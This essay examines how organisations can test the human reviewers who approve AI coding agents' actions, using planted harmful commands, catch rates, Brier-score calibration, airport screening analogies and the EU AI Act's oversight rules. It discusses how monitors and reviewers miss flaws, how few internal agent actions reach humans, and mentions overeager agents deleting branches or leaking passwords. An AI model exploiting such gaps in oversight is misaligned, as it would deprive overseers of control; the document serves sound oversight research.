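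*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares how often people override a machine with how often the machine is wrong, and concludes that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing it. Applying this rule requires a long record, because if 1% of actions are harmful, a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of seeing no harmful actions in a hundred and would correctly approve them all. The rule also doesn't test whether reviewers reject the right actions, since someone who rejects exactly 1% may be rejecting the wrong ones.

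Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply AI systems classed as high-risk in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Overseers must also be able to override the system and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

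None of this applies yet. The European Union's 2026 amendments set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most coding agents probably fall outside both groups.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how well overseers perform, and an overseer who knows about automation bias can still approve everything. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system rather than just a reviewer's presence. Demonstrating that ability would require some kind of test.

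### Proposals to plant known errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors, which it calls canaries, and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or retraining. It also recommends watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer disagreeing with the agent less and less often.

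Each of those signs could be innocent, because the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have got to know the project. Colleagues nearly always overturned some bookkeepers' corrections, yet those bookkeepers scored well on a behavioural measure of this kind. Planted errors are better evidence because the company knows the right answer hasn't changed.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want governments to ask AI companies what share of planted flaws gets past both the automated monitors and the people behind them. They estimate that less than 0.01% of the activity of agents working inside OpenAI and Anthropic reaches a human safety reviewer. Outside testers have already planted failures to measure what automated reviewers miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no public test of the people who check what the companies' internal monitors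 flag. (Anthropic's 1,053 testers were answering ordinary permission prompts.)

Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under their normal load with what a careful review finds when there is enough time. A large gap points to overload. If reviewers also miss errors when they have plenty of time, lighter queues won't help.

These tests would mostly measure catch rates. Of the proposals, Reid and colleagues' comes closest to scoring calibration. They suggest an exercise in which reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work and the organisation measures both their accuracy and confidence.

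### What confidence scores would add

Imagine two reviewers, Gita and Hugo, who each miss 8 of 20 planted commands. Gita put the chance of harm at 5% or more for six of her eight misses, while Hugo put it below 1% for all of his. Their catch rates are identical, but a second check of every command rated 5% or more would cover six of Gita's misses and none of Hugo's. Hugo needs training, or an automated check that doesn't depend on his estimates.

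Confident misses like Hugo's happen. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had overlooked a hidden defect were usually confident in their work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent and attributes such misses to people running generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. A company that knew which reviewers were confident when they missed a fault could look at what they had checked.

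Scoring also gives reviewers feedback, which they almost never get from ordinary approval work. In the experiments on X-rays and income predictions, feedback improved calibration, though partly by making people better at the task. In the income experiment, it did not reliably reduce over-reliance on the AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether scoring reviewers' calibration leads them to approve fewer harmful actions.

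### Why honesty gets the best Brier score

A company that scores confidence needs a score that people can't improve by misstating what they think. Suppose a reviewer believes that an action has a probability p of being harmful and reports r. The Brier score will be (1 − r)² if the action is harmful and r² if it isn't, so the reviewer should expect

expected score = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

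The last term doesn't depend on the report. The term (r − p)² is zero when the reviewer reports exactly what they believe and positive otherwise. Since lower scores are better, the reviewer's best strategy is to report honestly. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

A bonus for beating a cut-off removes the incentive to report honest probabilities. Suppose a reviewer judges ten test actions, correctly believes that each has an independent 30% chance of being harmful, and earns a bonus if her average Brier score is below 0.165.

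| What she reports | Expected Brier score | Harmful actions she can afford | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, her honest view | 0.21 | At most 1 | 15% |
| 20% | 0.22 | At most 2 | 38% |

A reviewer who earns a bonus for reaching a cut-off score can more than double her chance of getting it by understating the danger, even though this worsens her expected score. A prize for the best reviewer of the month has a similar effect, because extreme answers give a reviewer a better chance of beating everyone else. If pay instead falls by the same amount for each point the score worsens, with no cut-off, honest answers maximize a reviewer's average pay.

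Even a proper score encourages honest reports only if nothing else depends on the answer. If reporting 5% sends the action to a colleague and delays the reviewer's own work by ten minutes, a busy reviewer has a reason to report 2% instead. The score does little to discourage this, because an error of three percentage points adds only 0.0009 to it on average.

A reviewer can also be honest without being diligent. Reviewer A honestly reports the base rate every time without reading anything, and his Brier score is only 0.0085 worse per action than reviewer B's. A company that paid for low Brier scores would mostly be paying reviewers for having an easy queue.

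### Forecasters and experts who already get scores

Weather forecasters have used the Brier score since Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950, and studies in the 1970s found American rain forecasts to be well calibrated. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day learns every day whether it rained. It rains often enough to provide plenty of both outcomes, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

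Calibration is hard to score in approval work because harm is rare and often invisible, and because rejecting an action prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. If a company scored reviewers only on the actions they approved, whose effects it can sometimes observe, reviewers could protect their scores by rejecting anything doubtful.

Forecasts can be scored even when outcomes are slower to arrive, as in forecasting tournaments on world politics. In the tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, volunteers predicted events such as elections and ceasefires, and the organisers scored their forecasts with the Brier score. They worded each question so that, months later, people could agree on whether the event had happened. Agreeing on whether an AI action was what the user wanted is much harder.

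The best model for scoring reviewers is probably the mathematician Roger Cooke's method for combining experts' opinions on risks such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers "seed" questions whose answers the organisers can check. Experts give ranges instead of single numbers, and they get more weight in the final result if their ranges are narrow and match the true values well, so an expert who gives enormous ranges gains little from being calibrated, much as reviewer A gains little from always saying 4%.

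Cooke's experts know they are in a formal exercise and can think carefully about every question. A similar exam for reviewers would measure their judgement but not their attention at the end of a long afternoon, which only hidden tests in the live queue can measure. US airport security uses both kinds of test.

### Too few harmful actions

To estimate a reviewer's catch rate q to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a company needs roughly this many harmful actions:

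n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m²

Estimating a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points requires about 96 harmful actions. If 1% of reviewed actions are harmful, collecting that many would take about 9,600 reviews. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day would need 96 working days, and someone would have to work out which of the 9,600 actions were harmful. A margin of 5 points would take four times as long.

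Five seeded tests a day would supply 96 cases in about four weeks, though few developers would put up with that many. A company could instead measure a whole team by giving twenty reviewers five tests each, which would provide 100 cases, enough to estimate the group's catch rate roughly. Anthropic gave each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command, so it could estimate their overall catch rate to within about two percentage points but learned almost nothing about any one of them.

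Measuring calibration takes even more data. Suppose a reviewer gives many actions a 2% chance of being harmful, and the company wants to estimate to within one percentage point what share of them were harmful. That takes about 750 actions with known answers, all rated at 2%.

Seeded tests can't supply these directly, because whoever designs the tests decides what share of them are harmful. But the company can combine the tests with the real base rate, p. If h is the share of harmful tests that get a certain rating and a is the share of acceptable actions that get it, then in the real queue

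share of actions with that rating that are harmful = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × a]

For example, a reviewer might put the chance of harm at "1% or less" for 30% of harmful actions and 90% of acceptable ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, a quarter of the actions with this rating would be harmful, and the reviewer would look very overconfident. In a real queue where 1% of actions are harmful, about 0.3% of the actions with this rating would be harmful, so the rating would be accurate.

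The correction works only if the tests resemble real harmful actions and somebody knows the real base rate, which requires carefully auditing a random sample. Discrimination is easier to measure, because the AUC for harm doesn't depend on how common harmful actions are.

### What airports learned from planted test images

Airports have the longest public record of seeded tests. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings and records whether the screener spots it. Screeners get feedback on these images, and many airports use the results to decide who needs retraining.

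Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with digitally added threats from a European airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Threats added to loose items in a tray looked unrealistic 65% of the time, compared with 8% for threats added to a bag.

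Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the test images. Even if they had caught every unrealistic image, they would still have caught about 82% of the rest, so unrealistic images alone may not have inflated the figure much. But a realistic image of a gun may still be easier to find than a carefully hidden weapon. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats but is still useful for comparing them, because those who do better on test images also do better in a certification exam.

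Live tests with people are harder to disguise. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items to test screeners. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports and found that screeners did worse than in the airports' own tests. TSA officials suspected that staff had recognised the testers in the airports' own tests, since some airports struggled to find people the screeners didn't know. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with the airports.

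Planted tests are of little use if nobody acts on the results, and the audit also found that the TSA wasn't using much of its data. Nearly 14% of airports submitted no test-image results in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because new X-ray machines had the feature switched off, and nobody analysed national trends. GAO later reported that in October 2016 the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the data. Another GAO audit notes that independent covert tests still found deficiencies in screeners' performance in 2017.

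A badly chosen test would be even easier to recognise in agent review, because users know what they asked the agent to do. A command to delete a customer database would stand out in a session about the colours of a website. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses, which should look more natural. The software must also stop a test command from running if the reviewer approves it, without revealing the test beforehand.

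Seeded tests also change the base rate. One added harmful action per hundred would raise a 1% base rate to about 2%. For the reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false rejection, the optimal threshold would then catch 84% of harmful actions instead of 75%, but reject 16% of safe ones instead of 9%. Airports count the extra practice as a benefit, but a software team might not, since its developers would refuse many more useful commands to catch harmful ones that the company had invented. Telling reviewers the real base rate might help, though the search experiments suggest that people learn the rate from what they see.

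### Time, gaming and blame

Asking reviewers for a probability takes time. If the question adds three seconds to a prompt that people answer in eight, each decision takes over a third longer, and a hundred decisions take five more minutes. Reviewers who find the question tedious may answer it by habit, which would make the calibration scores worthless.

A company could ask reviewers for a probability on the seeded tests and on a random one in twenty ordinary actions, so that the question doesn't give the tests away. Reviewers could answer with one click on a scale that has several steps below 5%, where most honest answers belong. The question might also make reviewers look at the action again. If so, they would do better on prompts that include it than on the rest, and the company should compare the two.

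People can game any of these measures. A reviewer can meet a target catch rate by rejecting more of everything, or a target approval rate by approving more of everything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data in performance reviews, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it.

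Confidence records are especially easy to use against staff. After an accident, "you said you were 99% sure" sounds damning, even though a calibrated reviewer who says it a thousand times should be wrong about ten times. Staff who expect to be blamed this way will report more doubt than they feel, and the numbers will stop being useful for routing. The blame may also be misplaced if the prompt made the danger hard to see or the queue was too long.

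The remedies are mostly promises about how a company will use the data. It can report scores only for teams, share individual results only with the reviewer and a trainer, and not base pay or discipline on them. Whether staff believe these promises will depend on the employer. At the TSA, by contrast, screeners who repeatedly fail an annual skills exam can lose their positions. Screeners said that parts of the exam caused unnecessary anxiety and affected their performance, so the agency split it into quarterly parts and allowed practice runs on the practical tests. Pass rates then rose, but this may only mean that the old exam had understated screeners' abilities.

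### When nobody agrees on the answer

Scoring calibration requires a right answer for each case, and people often disagree about agent actions, as they do about borderline posts. When several people labelled the 125 actions in Turan's study as risky or not, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52).

A company could restrict the tests to actions on which an independent panel agrees. This would make the scores fair but probably too high, because the clearest cases are usually the easiest. For the remaining actions, reviewers could predict how the panel would split, as moderators could with borderline posts.

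### Whether the money is better spent elsewhere

Some people would improve the classifier instead of working on reviewers' calibration, and they can make a good argument from Anthropic's experiment. Its classifier blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught only 5% of those it let through. Doubling that 5% through training would stop about six more commands, while improving the classifier by five percentage points would stop about 53 more.

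Limiting what an agent can do may be better still. An agent can't leak a password it can't read, and a server that blocks the deletion of shared branches protects them from a tired developer or an overeager agent. These limits work as well on the five-hundredth prompt as on the first. But they get in the way of useful work, and users may loosen them, as many Claude Code users have loosened the rules about which commands need a prompt.

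This argument seems right for routine commands. A company that hasn't restricted its agents' access to production systems has more urgent things to do than ask developers for probabilities. But the two kinds of spending overlap, because a company also needs planted failures to find out what its automated reviewer misses. Once it has them, showing some to human reviewers and asking how sure they are costs relatively little. The company could also use the results to judge whether these reviewers add enough protection to justify interrupting them.

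### Decisions that people have to own

Another objection to replacing reviewers, raised by Reid and colleagues, is that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does. If an agent shuts down a hospital's booking system, the patients are entitled to an explanation from somebody who had the authority to prevent it. On this view, a person should approve consequential actions even where a classifier makes fewer mistakes.

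Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions they will always leave to people, such as starting a large training run, deploying a model or shutting down agents. To check that these people aren't just approving whatever an agent proposes, the companies would plant flawed proposals and report how many the decision-makers overrule.

Responsibility alone doesn't make people better at spotting flaws, and a person who answers for an action they couldn't understand is mainly someone to blame. The person in charge needs the time, information and skill to refuse. An automated reviewer can do some of the searching for problems, while that person decides which risks are acceptable and can answer for choosing the reviewer and its limits.

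Calibration scores are least practical for these decisions. An executive who approves a dozen deployments a year would need eight years to reach 96 decisions, let alone 96 harmful ones. Practice cases modeled on Cooke's seed questions could show whether such people tend to be overconfident. For the decisions themselves, having the person write down, before seeing the agent's recommendation, what would change their mind is probably more useful than a score.

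### Three sets of metrics compared

| Metrics | What a company needs | What it learns | What it can't see | How a reviewer could game them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate alone | A log of decisions | Whether behaviour has changed | Whether any decision was right | Reject a few actions at random |
| Catch rate and false rejection rate | Seeded tests and an audited sample of ordinary actions | Sensitivity (d′) and threshold | Which decisions the reviewer doubted | Learn to recognise the tests |
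| Both rates, plus calibration and discrimination | The same, a stated probability of harm for a sample of actions, and the real base rate | Which mistakes a second check could reach | Kinds of harm that the tests leave out | State whatever probability avoids extra work |

Moving from the first row to the second brings the larger gain, because a company with only an approval rate doesn't know whether its reviewers catch anything. It also takes more work, since someone has to write realistic tests and audit ordinary decisions. Moving to the third row then requires little more than adding a question to some of the prompts.

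Discrimination deserves priority over calibration when scoring reviewers' confidence. A company can adjust its cutoff for a reviewer who consistently understates the danger, but no adjustment helps with a reviewer like Finn, whose answers never vary.
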